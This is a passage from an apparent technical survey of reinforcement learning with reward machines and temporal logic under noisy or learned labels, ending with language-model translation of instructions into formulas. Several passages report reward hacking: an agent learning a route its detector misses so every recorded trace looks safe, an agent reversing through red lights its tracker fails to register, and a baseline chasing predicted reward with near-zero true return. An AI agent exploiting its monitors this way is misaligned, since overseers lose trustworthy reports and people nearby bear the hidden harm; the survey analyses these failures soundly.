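
A program that reads labels from a camera will sometimes get them wrong. Suppose a detector for the corridor's coffee machine raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 steps is then

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

One false alarm can spoil a run, because no later label returns the automaton from $q_1$ to $q_0$. With three such detectors, one per proposition, about 99.8% of runs contain a false alarm. With a single detector, keeping 95% of runs free of false alarms requires a rate of at most one false alarm in about 3,900 steps.

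Missed events can be easier to repair. If the detector overlooks the coffee machine, the agent can leave the cell and come back, as long as the second reading doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Missing a plant that the agent should avoid is worse, because the automaton stays in a safe state and nothing later corrects the error.

### A reward machine with a hidden state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) gives a general framework for this problem. A noisy reward machine environment consists of an environment, a reward machine, the true labelling function and an abstraction model, which is any program that estimates task-relevant facts from what the agent has observed so far. The agent never sees the true labels. During training it receives the true rewards, which depend on those labels, but the finished policy can run without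 the rewards.

They prove that this is equivalent to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent's observations may not reveal the state. The hidden state is the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and reward-machine state. It changes as in the product MDP, but the agent can no longer read $u$ and has to infer it from its past observations and actions.

A better detector doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because it computes its output from the agent's history and so adds no information. It can only make a good policy easier to learn. For the same reason, an agent that observes the full environment state loses nothing in principle when it can't see the true labels.

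An agent with partial observations can lose a lot of reward if it can't see the labels. Li and colleagues give an example with two hidden states, in which the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the state. A proposition is true in only one of the states, so after its first move an agent that sees the labels knows which action to take, but without them it has to guess.

### Three ways to track progress

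The running example is a mining robot in a small grid. It has to dig up gold and take it to a depot for a reward of 1. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot knows its position but can't tell gold from pyrite, and has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. For the two pyrite cells, these estimates are 0.6 and 0.3.

The naive method turns each probability into a yes or no using a threshold of 0.5 and moves the reward machine accordingly. After one dig at the 0.6 cell, it records that the robot has gold.

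Independent belief updating keeps a probability $b_t(u)$ for each reward-machine state. If $p_t(\sigma)$ is the estimated probability of label $\sigma$ at step $t$, the update is

$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma} b_{t-1}(u')\; p_t(\sigma)\; \mathbf{1}\bigl[\delta(u',\sigma) = u\bigr],$$

where the last factor is 1 if $\sigma$ takes the machine from $u'$ to $u$ and 0 otherwise. This looks like a careful treatment of uncertainty, but it counts every estimate as new evidence. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at the 0.3 cell. After $k$ digs, the method gives a probability of $1 - 0.7^k$ that the robot has gold:

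| Digs at the same cell | Independent updating | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The 83% figure would be correct if the robot dug at five different cells, each with its own 30% chance of gold. At a single cell, either every dig yields gold or none does, so the last four digs add no information. The formula ignores this correlation between errors.

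The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the reward-machine state directly from the whole history. In the mining grid, it uses a simple rule that updates the belief only at the first dig in each cell. In larger environments, Li and colleagues train a recurrent network on recorded histories together with the true machine states.

All three methods can track the machine's state perfectly if the environment is fully observable and the detector is ideal. With partial observations, only direct prediction can always do so. Suppose the office robot passes the coffee machine in the dark, with a 50% chance that it picked up a cup, and later sees that its tray is empty. The correct probability of $q_1$ drops to zero, but independent updating can't lower its estimate because no label leads from $q_1$ back to $q_0$.

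### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mining grid and in three harder environments. Traffic Light and Kitchen are small gridworlds with partial views. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to fetch a package and return, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but it can't tell from outside the kitchen whether they are. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done. Colour Matching is a continuous simulation in which a robot car must touch the pillar of the colour named in an instruction and then enter a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

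In these three environments the detectors were neural networks. The team recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each environment, and the simulator supplied the correct labels and machine states. The team trained the policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for neural networks. One comparison agent had a memory but no reward machine, and another, the "oracle", had access to the true labels.

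Averaged over eight runs, direct prediction learned about as fast as the oracle and reached similar returns in all four environments. The agent with only a memory made little progress in any of them. Results for the other two methods depended on the environment:

| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several cells |
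| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders around outside | does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

In Traffic Light, the chance that the unseen light is red tends to be below 50%, so the naive tracker rounds this down and records no violation. In Kitchen, the same rounding happens to help. Each chore is probably not done, so the tracker treats all three as undone and the agent goes in to check. Independent updating fails in Kitchen for the same reason as in the mine. After ten steps outside, it gives each chore a 98% chance of having been done and all three together about 95%, when the correct figure for all three is 1 in 27.

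Colour Matching shows that an agent can sometimes work around a poor tracker. On recordings of random behaviour, only direct prediction tracked the machine accurately. But the uncertainty was greatest when the car was almost close enough to a pillar to count as touching it, and a trained agent could avoid this by driving closer.

The good results of direct prediction depend on a simulator to supply the true machine states for its training data. They also apply to only one reward machine at a time. A multi-task LTL policy would need either a new tracker for each formula or one that works across formulas, which this study doesn't provide. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may be too rare in real tasks for a network to learn to recognise.

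### Learning the task from wrong labels

In these experiments, the designer supplied the reward machine. Other methods learn the machine while the agent explores, so a wrong label can also corrupt the learned description of the task.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ten-cell environment where a robot must bring coffee to an office without meeting an obstacle. The robot's sensors wrongly place an obstacle in the coffee cell and a second office next to the real one. A robot that completes the task gets its reward, but according to its labels it has hit an obstacle.

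No reward machine fits these labels. For instance, a robot that carries coffee into the false office and then moves to the real one produces the same labels as one that bumps into a wall and stays in the false office. Only the first earns the reward. A reward machine's only input is the labels, so it would have to reward both robots or neither.

Verginis and colleagues update the label estimates and the reward machine together. Each sensor reading changes the estimated probability that a proposition is true in a given cell, and the program treats the proposition as true if that probability is at least 0.5. They prove that the algorithm eventually finds a reward machine equivalent to the task's and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof requires episodes to be long enough and the estimated labels to be more likely right than wrong from some point on. A camera that misreads the same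 shadow on every visit would not meet the second condition. The method also keeps an estimate for every cell, which suits a grid much better than a continuous world.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, which leaves the sensors as they are and looks for a reward machine that explains most of the evidence. The program samples several possible label sequences from each run. If the sensor reading implies an 80% chance of coffee at some step, coffee appears there in about 80% of the samples. A logic-based learning program then searches for the reward machine with the lowest total penalty, which increases with each rule and each sample the machine gets wrong. It can therefore ignore a few strange sequences instead of adding states to explain them.

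Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, extended the method to neural-network policies and the water world. They tested it at "sensor confidences" of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. These numbers are easy to misread, because a confidence of 0.8 means that a detection is correct 80% of the time, not that the sensor errs on 20% of steps. In an office of 108 cells, two of them with coffee, a sensor that is right on 99% of steps gives a confidence of only

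$$\frac{0.99 \cdot \tfrac{2}{108}}{0.99 \cdot \tfrac{2}{108} + 0.01 \cdot \tfrac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65,$$

since the robot is almost always somewhere without coffee. A confidence of 0.8 in that office requires a sensor that errs on only about one step in 213. The noisiest main experiments therefore assumed a better detector than the one with 1% false alarms.

In these experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. When the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, the sensors for both were noisy. The comparison methods were ISA, which learns a reward machine and assumes that labels are correct, and a recurrent network without a reward machine. A third agent received a correct handwritten reward machine.

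| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noisy labels | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: coffee | solved at every level | much worse than without noise | not reliably solved |
| Office: coffee and mail | solved at every level | worse still | not solved |
| Office: A, B, C, D in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | does not converge | not solved |
| Water: red, green, blue | solved at every level | much worse than without noise | much slower |
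| Water: red before green, blue at any time | solved at every level | much worse than without noise | solved, but more slowly |
| Water: red, green, blue, cyan | solved at every level | fails even without noise | no progress |

ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because Parac and colleagues attribute it to their training setup, which gave the learning program too many examples at once. On the other tasks, ISA did well with correct labels and badly with noisy ones, so noise probably caused the poor results there.

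At a confidence of 0.8, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each correct detection is kept in sampling with probability 0.8, at most 51% of samples from a successful three-place run are free of errors, and at most 33% from a five-place run. Noise also increased computing time. For the four-place task, learning the reward machine took 0.2% of the running time on average without noise and 27% at a confidence of 0.8.

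The earlier version also had trouble when all the relevant sensors were noisy. In 2024 Parać and colleagues found that the coffee task didn't finish within 24 hours at a sensor confidence of 0.5, and they considered 0.75 a soft limit for reliable use. For the coffee sensor in the 108-cell office, a confidence of 0.75 means an error on about one step in 160.

A more realistic test replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes in the office. Their average F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed detections into a number from 0 to 1 (no errors), ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the correct handwritten machine, but neither reached optimal performance, so even in a gridworld, knowing the task exactly did not make up for the classifiers' errors.

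Prob-IRM also uses independent belief updating, so it overcounts repeated readings. In one worked example, the robot stays at a coffee cell and receives the same reading three times, which raises the belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments, unlike in Kitchen. But they saw a related problem when all the relevant sensors were noisy. Small probabilities of having finished the task added up until the program ended the episode too early. The learned machine outperformed the handwritten one because it accumulated these probabilities more slowly.

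Each of these methods still requires some exact information. Li and colleagues use true rewards and correctly labelled training data, Verginis and colleagues let the agent observe the true reward, and Prob-IRM requires a correct record of whether each episode succeeded or failed. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could judge this. Giving one verdict per episode takes much less work than labelling every step correctly, and some other methods use such rewards to train the labeller itself. In a gridworld, the simulator provides the verdict automatically.

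### What a guarantee covers

A proof that a policy satisfies a formula is a statement about a sequence of labels. If the labels come from a detector, the proof covers what the detector reported. Let $e$ be the probability that a run contains at least one wrong label. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the true labels satisfy } \varphi) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{the detected labels satisfy } \varphi) - e.$$

Suppose the detected labels satisfy the formula in 99% of runs. If the detector makes one error per 100,000 steps, $e$ is about 0.2% for a 200-step run, and the agent really satisfies the formula in at least 98.8% of runs. With one error per 100 steps, $e$ is 87% and the lower bound falls to 12%.

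This bound can be too pessimistic, because many errors don't change the verdict. For $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{plant}$, a false alarm makes a safe run look unsafe, which lowers the reward but doesn't break a plant. Only missed plants make the guarantee too optimistic.

The rate at which the detector misses plants on random runs may not hold for the trained policy. Suppose one route to the desk crosses a plant that the camera always detects, and another crosses a plant in deep shadow that it never detects. If training rewards depend on the detected labels, the agent learns to take the second route. The detector then misses a plant on every run, even if it missed very few on random runs, and every recorded trace satisfies the formula. The naive agent in Traffic Light had correct training rewards, but its own tracker also showed no violation as it reversed through red lights.

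Checking a recorded run with the same labels repeats their mistakes. An independent camera or a person watching the video can catch some of them. A proof can include a model of the sensor's errors, but it then depends on that model being right, including its assumptions about which errors occur together.

### Predicates such as "nobody is harmed"

People can at least agree on the correct label for a plant, but some proposals for safe AI need predicates that are much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove that an AI system meets a formal safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, while the threats that matter arise in a physical world too complex to model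 or measure precisely enough.

In temporal logic, the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{harm}$ is as simple as the Atari safety rules. Almost all the difficulty is in the labelling function, which has to determine from a single transition whether somebody has come to harm. But harm may appear only after the run has ended, for example when someone slips an hour later on coffee that the robot spilled. Whether the robot caused the harm can also depend on what would have happened without it, which no sensor can observe.

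A designer can replace the broad predicate with narrower ones that sensors can measure, such as "contact force below a limit" or "at least a metre from any person". A proof about these narrower predicates is useful but limited. A robot that always keeps a metre away from people can't hand anyone a cup, and it can still create a hazard by leaving a puddle on the stairs.

Rare harm is also harder to detect. If harm occurs on one step in 10,000 and the detector is right 99% of the time, only about 1% of its alarms are real. A learned detector also has few real cases to train on, the difficulty Li and colleagues raise about rare transitions.

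A formal objective can still be useful when its labels are imperfect. A reward function learned from human judgements also has to recognise harm, and it may mix this recognition with everything else it has learned. With a named proposition, engineers can test the detector separately, measure how often it fails and replace it without changing the formula. This is a bigger advantage for "plant" and "contact force", where a careful observer can establish the right answer, than for "harm", where two careful observers may watch the same recording and disagree.

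## Experiments that learn the labels from observations

In the experiments with unreliable labels, the neural-network detectors had learned from examples that a simulator labelled correctly. An agent in a new building has no such examples. Suppose it knows that its task is $\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{desk})$ but not what a coffee machine or a desk looks like. It receives camera images and an occasional reward. Since the reward depends on the labels, it carries some information about them, and several recent methods use it to learn the labelling function.

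### From rewards back to labels

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, describe the current form of the neural reward machine, which they introduced in 2024. It joins a classifier to an automaton that a training program can differentiate. The classifier is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each proposition, plus one for "none of them". The automaton becomes a set of matrices, one per proposition. In the corridor, with the automaton states in the order $q_0$ to $q_3$, the matrix for coffee is

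$$T_{\text{coffee}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row means that coffee takes $q_0$ to $q_1$, and the other rows mean that it changes nothing else. If $\tilde p_t(j)$ is the classifier's probability for proposition $j$ at step $t$, the program updates its belief about the automaton state and predicts the reward by

$$\tilde q_t = \sum_j \tilde p_t(j)\;\tilde q_{t-1}\,T_j, \qquad \tilde r_t = \tilde q_t R,$$

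where $R$ lists the reward that belongs to each automaton state. This is the same independent updating that overcounted repeated readings in the mining grid. It does less harm here as training proceeds, because it is exact once the classifier's probabilities are all 0 or 1.

Take a run in which the agent fetches the coffee from cell 1 and carries it to cell 5. Early in training, the classifier might give cell 1 probabilities of 0.4 for coffee, 0.3 for desk, 0.1 for plant and 0.2 for nothing, and give cell 5 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. If it already recognises the cells in between as empty, the belief develops like this:

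| After | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| cell 5 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The predicted probability of a reward of 1 is therefore 0.20. The agent did receive that reward, so the cross-entropy error is $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$. Raising the probability of coffee in cell 1 and of desk in cell 5 to 0.9 each would cut the error to 0.21. The training program traces the error back through the matrices, which stay fixed, and adjusts the classifier to raise those probabilities.

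Failed runs also help train the classifier. If the agent walks straight to the desk and gets no reward, a classifier that mistook cell 4 for the coffee machine would have predicted one, so the program corrects the classifier.

The agent learns its policy at the same time, with the observation and the current belief as input. Training is difficult at first because a random policy produces few informative runs and the belief is still wrong. Simultaneous learning also interferes with some remedies for sparse reward. Algorithms that store old experiences would also store beliefs from an outdated classifier. Counterfactual updates, which greatly help agents with exact labels, would multiply the classifier's mistakes. Umili and colleagues leave both methods to future work.

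### Wrong labels that fit the rewards

A classifier can predict every reward correctly and still be wrong about the labels, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose every recorded run in the corridor that enters cell 2 goes on to cell 1. A classifier that wrongly puts the coffee machine in cell 2 would still predict all the rewards. One run that turns back at cell 2 and reaches the desk without a reward would reveal the mistake, so more varied data solves this case.

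Other shortcuts remain no matter how much data is collected. Umili and colleagues discuss a gridworld in which the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. With a reward only at the end, a successful run shows that the last observation was one of the three, but not which one, and unsuccessful runs give no information. They therefore also use a denser reward that rises as the automaton gets closer to its final state. This helps the classifier find the three cells, but not learn which name belongs to which cell. The three are interchangeable in the formula, so all six ways of assigning the names give the same predictions.

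The mix-up is harmless in this task because the agent earns its reward whatever it calls the cells, but it becomes dangerous when someone gives the same agent a new formula, such as "reach the door and never touch the lava".

Training on a second formula can also correct swapped names. If the agent also trains on "pickaxe, then door", a classifier that has swapped those two names will predict a reward for visiting the objects in the wrong order.

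### Ten thousand formulas and one classifier

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to multi-task LTL policies. It converts 10,000 formulas into automata before training and gives each formula its own neural reward machine. All the machines share one classifier, so the classifier must learn labels that account for the rewards of every task.

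The rest of the agent is LTL2Action with the simulator's labels removed. At each step, the agent progresses the formula using the proposition that the classifier rates most likely. Pannacci and colleagues pretrain the network that encodes the formula on a toy problem and then leave it unchanged. The reward is 1 when the run has satisfied the formula, −1 when it can no longer do so, and 0 otherwise. The classifier trains only on runs that ended in a reward or penalty and runs in which its labels wrongly implied that the formula had been satisfied or could no longer be.

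The first environment is a 7 by 7 grid with five kinds of item (pickaxe, lava, door, apple and egg), each in two cells. The agent receives a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels, centred on its own position. The layout changes every episode, because in a fixed layout the classifier would only have to memorise one image per item. The second environment is FlatWorld. In this version, the coloured circles move to new places each episode and never overlap.

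The experiments use two families of tasks. In ordered tasks, the agent must complete one or more sequences of events, which it can interleave. Avoidance tasks add one item that the agent must not touch until it has finished. Pannacci and colleagues also tested the trained policies on formulas with longer sequences, or more sequences, than in training. In the grid, they trained on ordered tasks with sequences of up to five events and tested on sequences of fifteen.

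The comparison includes an agent with true labels and a 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu. Pannacci and colleagues consider this the only earlier multi-task method that works without a labelling function. Kuo and colleagues train a small recurrent network for each proposition and each operator and connect them in the shape of the formula. Their agent does not output which propositions are true, so nobody can check its labels. The table gives the average return over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

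| Tasks | Test formulas | Learned labels | True labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered | as in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| | longer | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| | more sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid, avoidance | as in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| | longer | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| | more sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld, ordered | as in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
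| | longer | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| | more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | as in training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |
| | longer | −0.207 | −0.175 | −0.250 |
| | more sequences | −0.185 | −0.152 | −0.299 |

In the grid, learning the labels hardly reduced performance. The classifier converged within a million steps, 5% of the training run. Learned labels did slightly better on longer avoidance tasks, but that is probably chance. The method of Kuo and colleagues did much worse on long formulas, though these tasks are much longer than the ones in their own study.

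FlatWorld is slightly harder to label because the classifier has to distinguish positions just inside a circle from those just outside. On ordered tasks, the classifier's accuracy passed 95% but did not reach 100%. An ordered task can't be violated, so the return there is the fraction of tasks solved. With two sequences instead of one, agents with learned labels failed on 7.0% of tasks, about four times the 1.7% failure rate of agents with true labels.

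Every agent failed FlatWorld's avoidance tasks, including the one with true labels, so the labels can't be the main cause. The classifier again exceeded 95%, even without a competent policy, probably because each violation brings an immediate penalty that can be traced to a particular observation. In the grid, too, the classifier learned faster on avoidance tasks than on ordered ones, where it gets no information until the agent has completed the whole formula.

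The policy method is a more likely cause. LTL2Action had the lowest success rate of the six methods in every world of the JAXOLOTL comparison, while methods such as DeepLTL handled avoidance on a continuous plane well. Pannacci and colleagues note that their classifier would work with other ways of describing the remaining task to the policy, but they tested only one.

### One proposition at a time, and each one a place

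Pannacci and colleagues assume that propositions exclude one another, so the classifier only has to choose one answer from a list. They point out that this loses no generality, since a designer can treat every combination of propositions as a proposition of its own. But $n$ propositions have $2^n$ combinations, and the classifier needs examples of each one that occurs. Umili and colleagues shorten the list with domain knowledge, which someone has to supply in advance. In a video task with nine propositions, they cut 512 combinations to 32 by noting, for example, that nobody walks and runs at the same time.

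The propositions also all describe the agent's location. "Egg" is true when the agent stands on an egg's cell, and "red" is true when it is inside the red circle. The images are clean drawings in which an egg always looks the same. Pannacci and colleagues name noisy observations and propositions about something other than the agent's location as future work. Almost everything a household robot would need to recognise, such as whether a cup is full, falls into the second group.

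### Labelled recordings instead of rewards

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the agent gets no reward from outside but starts with recordings in which every step carries the correct labels. It uses these recordings to train an ordinary classifier that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each proposition, so several propositions can be true at once. When a designer supplies a reward machine, the agent labels its own experience, runs the machine on those labels and learns from the resulting rewards.

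Their harder environment, DrawerWorld, is adapted from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. A gripper can open two drawers and move three boxes. The 11 propositions state whether each drawer is open, whether the gripper has lifted each box, and whether each box is in each drawer. These propositions describe objects, unlike those in the experiments of Pannacci and colleagues. The researchers steered the arm by hand to record 350 runs, none of which dealt directly with more than one box.

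An arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so the agent also needs guidance towards its first label. It learns this from the same recordings. A single network estimates, for each proposition and each negation, how soon the agent could make it true, on a scale where 1 means at once and 0 means never. If $V_\varphi(s)$ is this estimate for the condition $\varphi$ on a transition of the reward machine, the value of being in state $s$ with the machine in $u$ is roughly

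$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{(u,\,u',\,\varphi,\,r)} V_\varphi(s)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v(u')\bigr),$$

where the maximum runs over the transitions out of $u$, $r$ is the transition's reward and $v(u')$ is a rough value for the next machine state. For "A or B" the program takes the larger of the two estimates, and for "A and B" the smaller. The agent uses $V$ for reward shaping. The shortcut for "and" can mislead, since two conditions that exclude each other may each be easy to reach, but the network's 22 outputs are enough to give an estimate for any formula over the 11 propositions.

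The agent learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in that order every time, although no recording showed anyone handling more than one. It held the red box about twice as long as the person in the best recording. In another task, it had to lift the green box, first revealing it if it was hidden in a closed drawer, and its average return was 0.61 out of 1. Without the shaping, or with shaping based only on the reward machine's state, the agent scored zero on all three tasks. That fits the earlier finding that an automaton can't guide an agent to an event the agent has never caused.

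One comparison agent skipped the propositions and trained a network to predict each task's reward directly from the recordings. In DrawerWorld, the agent learned to collect high predicted rewards, but its true return stayed near zero. Li and colleagues warn that their own method can suffer the same kind of reward hacking if the classifier labels a proposition incorrectly.

In DrawerWorld, the agent receives the positions of the gripper, drawers and boxes as numbers, so the classifier never has to find a box in an image. The other environment, a gridworld with coloured shapes, does use image-like input, but its layers already separate the colours and shapes. A hand-written function supplies the labels in both. Li and colleagues suggest that people could supply them outside a simulator. For the gridworld's 5,000 recordings of 100 steps, people would have to give 2.5 million yes-or-no answers,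 which would take about 700 hours at one second each. DrawerWorld needed far fewer recordings because the researchers chose what to show in them.

### Learning the automaton, or writing conditions on the observation

Neural reward machines still require someone to write the formula. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes this requirement by learning the matrices too. The designer chooses only the number of symbols and the number of automaton states. In gridworlds with coordinates or images as input, the method generally beat recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with something to avoid. Giving it 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference, but it was given the true number of symbols in all the experiments.

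However, the symbols it learns have no names. Swapping two of them, along with their matrices, changes no prediction. The result gives the agent a useful structured memory and may describe the task well, but a designer can't use it to state an objective such as "never step on a plant" until somebody has worked out which symbol, if any, means plant.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labels instead. Its machine reads the observation directly, and each transition has a condition on the observation, such as "$x$ is at least 4 and less than 5". In one of the paper's two algorithms, the user supplies the machine. The other starts with a one-state machine and compares its rewards with the environment's. Whenever they differ, the algorithm stores the run and searches for a new machine that fits all stored runs. Krug and Neider report that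 their methods match existing reward-machine methods and outperform ordinary baselines.

They also give a practical reason why temporal-logic methods have spread so little. Standard reinforcement learning environments return only an observation and a reward, so anyone who wants to use a reward machine first has to write a labelling function that is general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each. Conditions on the observation remove the need for that function but, like those of Olivieri and colleagues, they work only when the numbers in the observation are meaningful. In the office world the observation is a pair of coordinates, and "at the desk" is a small rectangle. An image from Pannacci and colleagues' grid has 9,408 numbers, and nobody could write down the inequalities that hold when the agent stands on an egg.

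### Where the training reward comes from

As Pannacci and colleagues say, their agent learns without access to the labelling function, but the simulator still uses that function. It applies the true labelling function $L$ to every state, checks the resulting labels against the formula and gives a reward of 1, 0 or −1 accordingly. The true labels thus reach the classifier indirectly, through rewards that are never wrong. Li and colleagues similarly point out that the few earlier methods that do without a given labelling function depend on a reward that someone designed.

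In a real building, a person could judge each run, as Parac and colleagues suggest for their method, but would have to notice the exact moment when the task succeeds or fails. The grid classifier had converged after a million steps, which would mean judging 20,000 runs if each averaged 50 steps. At one step per second, the robot would have to run continuously for more than 11 days to complete those steps, and for about 230 days to complete the full 20 million training steps. Once the classifier was reliable, the agent could compute its own rewards, as in Ground-Compose-Reinforce, but any remaining classifier errors could also cause errors in the reward.

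A sensor could replace the person for some tasks. For example, a scale on the desk can confirm that coffee has arrived, because the cup is still there at the end. But a robot that visits the mail room before the desk leaves no such evidence, and a rule like "never touch the plant" needs constant monitoring. A designer would also need a separate arrangement for each kind of formula, which would be hard to provide when training on 10,000 formulas. A pretrained vision-language model could act as the judge, but it would then be supplying the labels.

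Umili and colleagues ran one test on real camera footage, but it involved no agent. The videos come from CAVIAR, a set of staged surveillance scenes in which actors walk about and meet. People had marked each frame as "moving", "meeting" or "no event", and a three-state automaton described how these events follow from simpler ones, such as one person walking while close to another. The classifier had to learn whether each person was walking, running, active or inactive from the frame-by-frame event labels alone. With eight training videos, the system reached an F1 score of 0.85 on three test videos, against 0.78 for the best network without the automaton. This lead is uncertain because scores varied by more than 0.1 between runs, and each figure comes from whichever of three learning rates scored best on the test videos. The supervision was also much richer than a reward at the end of a run,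 because people had labelled all 2,675 training frames and supplied boxes around the actors.

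## Tests of language models as translators from instructions to formulas

Agents that learn their labels from rewards still need a formula that someone has written, and most people who might give a robot an instruction can't write one. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), Schön, Banse and colleagues call this difficulty one of the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods, along with scalability. Many researchers now use language models to translate everyday instructions into temporal logic.

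### One sentence with two meanings

Suppose someone tells the office robot, "do not enter the lab until the mail has arrived". The obvious translation is

$$\neg\text{lab} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{mail}.$$

This is the ordinary "until" of LTL, also called strong until, and it requires the mail to arrive at some step. The speaker may only have meant that the robot should stay out in the meantime, whether or not the mail ever comes. Weak until, written $\mathsf{W}$, expresses that:

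$$\neg\text{lab} \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{mail} \;=\; (\neg\text{lab} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{mail}) \vee \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lab}.$$

| Run | Strong until | Weak until |
|---|---|---|
| The mail arrives, then the robot enters the lab | true | true |
| The robot enters the lab, then the mail arrives | false | false |
| The mail never arrives and the robot stays out | false | true |
| The mail never arrives and the robot enters the lab | false | false |

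The formulas differ only on the third run, where the robot has obeyed but gets no reward under strong until. If the robot could fetch the mail itself, strong until would also give it a reason to do so. The two automata have the same states and transitions and differ only in whether the waiting state is accepting.

The two versions become equivalent if the instruction also sends the robot into the lab. Adding $\mathsf{F}\,\text{lab}$ rules out $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lab}$, so both require the mail to arrive first.

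Even specialists don't use weak until and strong until consistently. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists 15 common patterns of robot instruction. The pattern for waiting in one place until something happens uses weak until, with a note that the event may never happen, but an example in the paper's GPT-4 prompt translates "wait at b till you see h" with strong until.

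### Four translators from 2023

Most translators first replace each phrase that names a place or event with a placeholder. They then translate the resulting "lifted" sentence into a formula and put the names back. A lifted sentence about a kitchen looks much like one about a warehouse, so a model can learn from both.

Lang2LTL, a system by Liu and colleagues, translates instructions into formulas in three steps. An example instruction is to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank.

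1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A program turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for every entry in a database of landmarks and picks the closest entry, here a Walmart and a Chase bank.
3. A smaller language model, T5, translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into $\mathsf{F}\,A \wedge (\neg A \;\mathsf{U}\; B)$, and the program replaces A and B with the landmarks.

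Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 49,655 sentences made from 1,156 commands by swapping placeholders. They then tested the full system, Lang2LTL, on street-map landmarks in 21 cities. Its first two steps were each right about 98% of the time, and the whole system was right 81.8% of the time. On two sets of commands from earlier studies, it scored 49% and 78% without further training. Formulas of a kind absent from the training data were harder, and the fine-tuned models' most common error was a valid formula that matched none of the known patterns. If two landmarks fit a description equally well, such as two branches of Starbucks, Lang2LTL picks one at random.

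Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) concentrated on training data in *NL2TL*. A program generated random formulas in signal temporal logic, GPT-3 described them in English, and people corrected the descriptions. This took about 150 hours of human work and produced 15,108 lifted pairs, to which the team added about 13,000 from earlier datasets. Their fine-tuned T5 correctly translated 97.5% of test sentences of the same kind and 90.1% of sentences written by volunteers. The complete system, which used GPT-3 to pick out the propositions, scored 95% to 97% in three domains. GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 62% to 87% on a smaller sample.

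*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model for a formula and a list showing which part of the sentence became which part of the formula. The user can correct an entry in the list, and the program prompts the model again. For example, the model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as $\mathsf{G}(a \wedge b)$, which requires $a$ to be true at every step. When a user changes the entry for "b holds as well" to "$\to b$", the result becomes $\mathsf{G}(a \to b)$.

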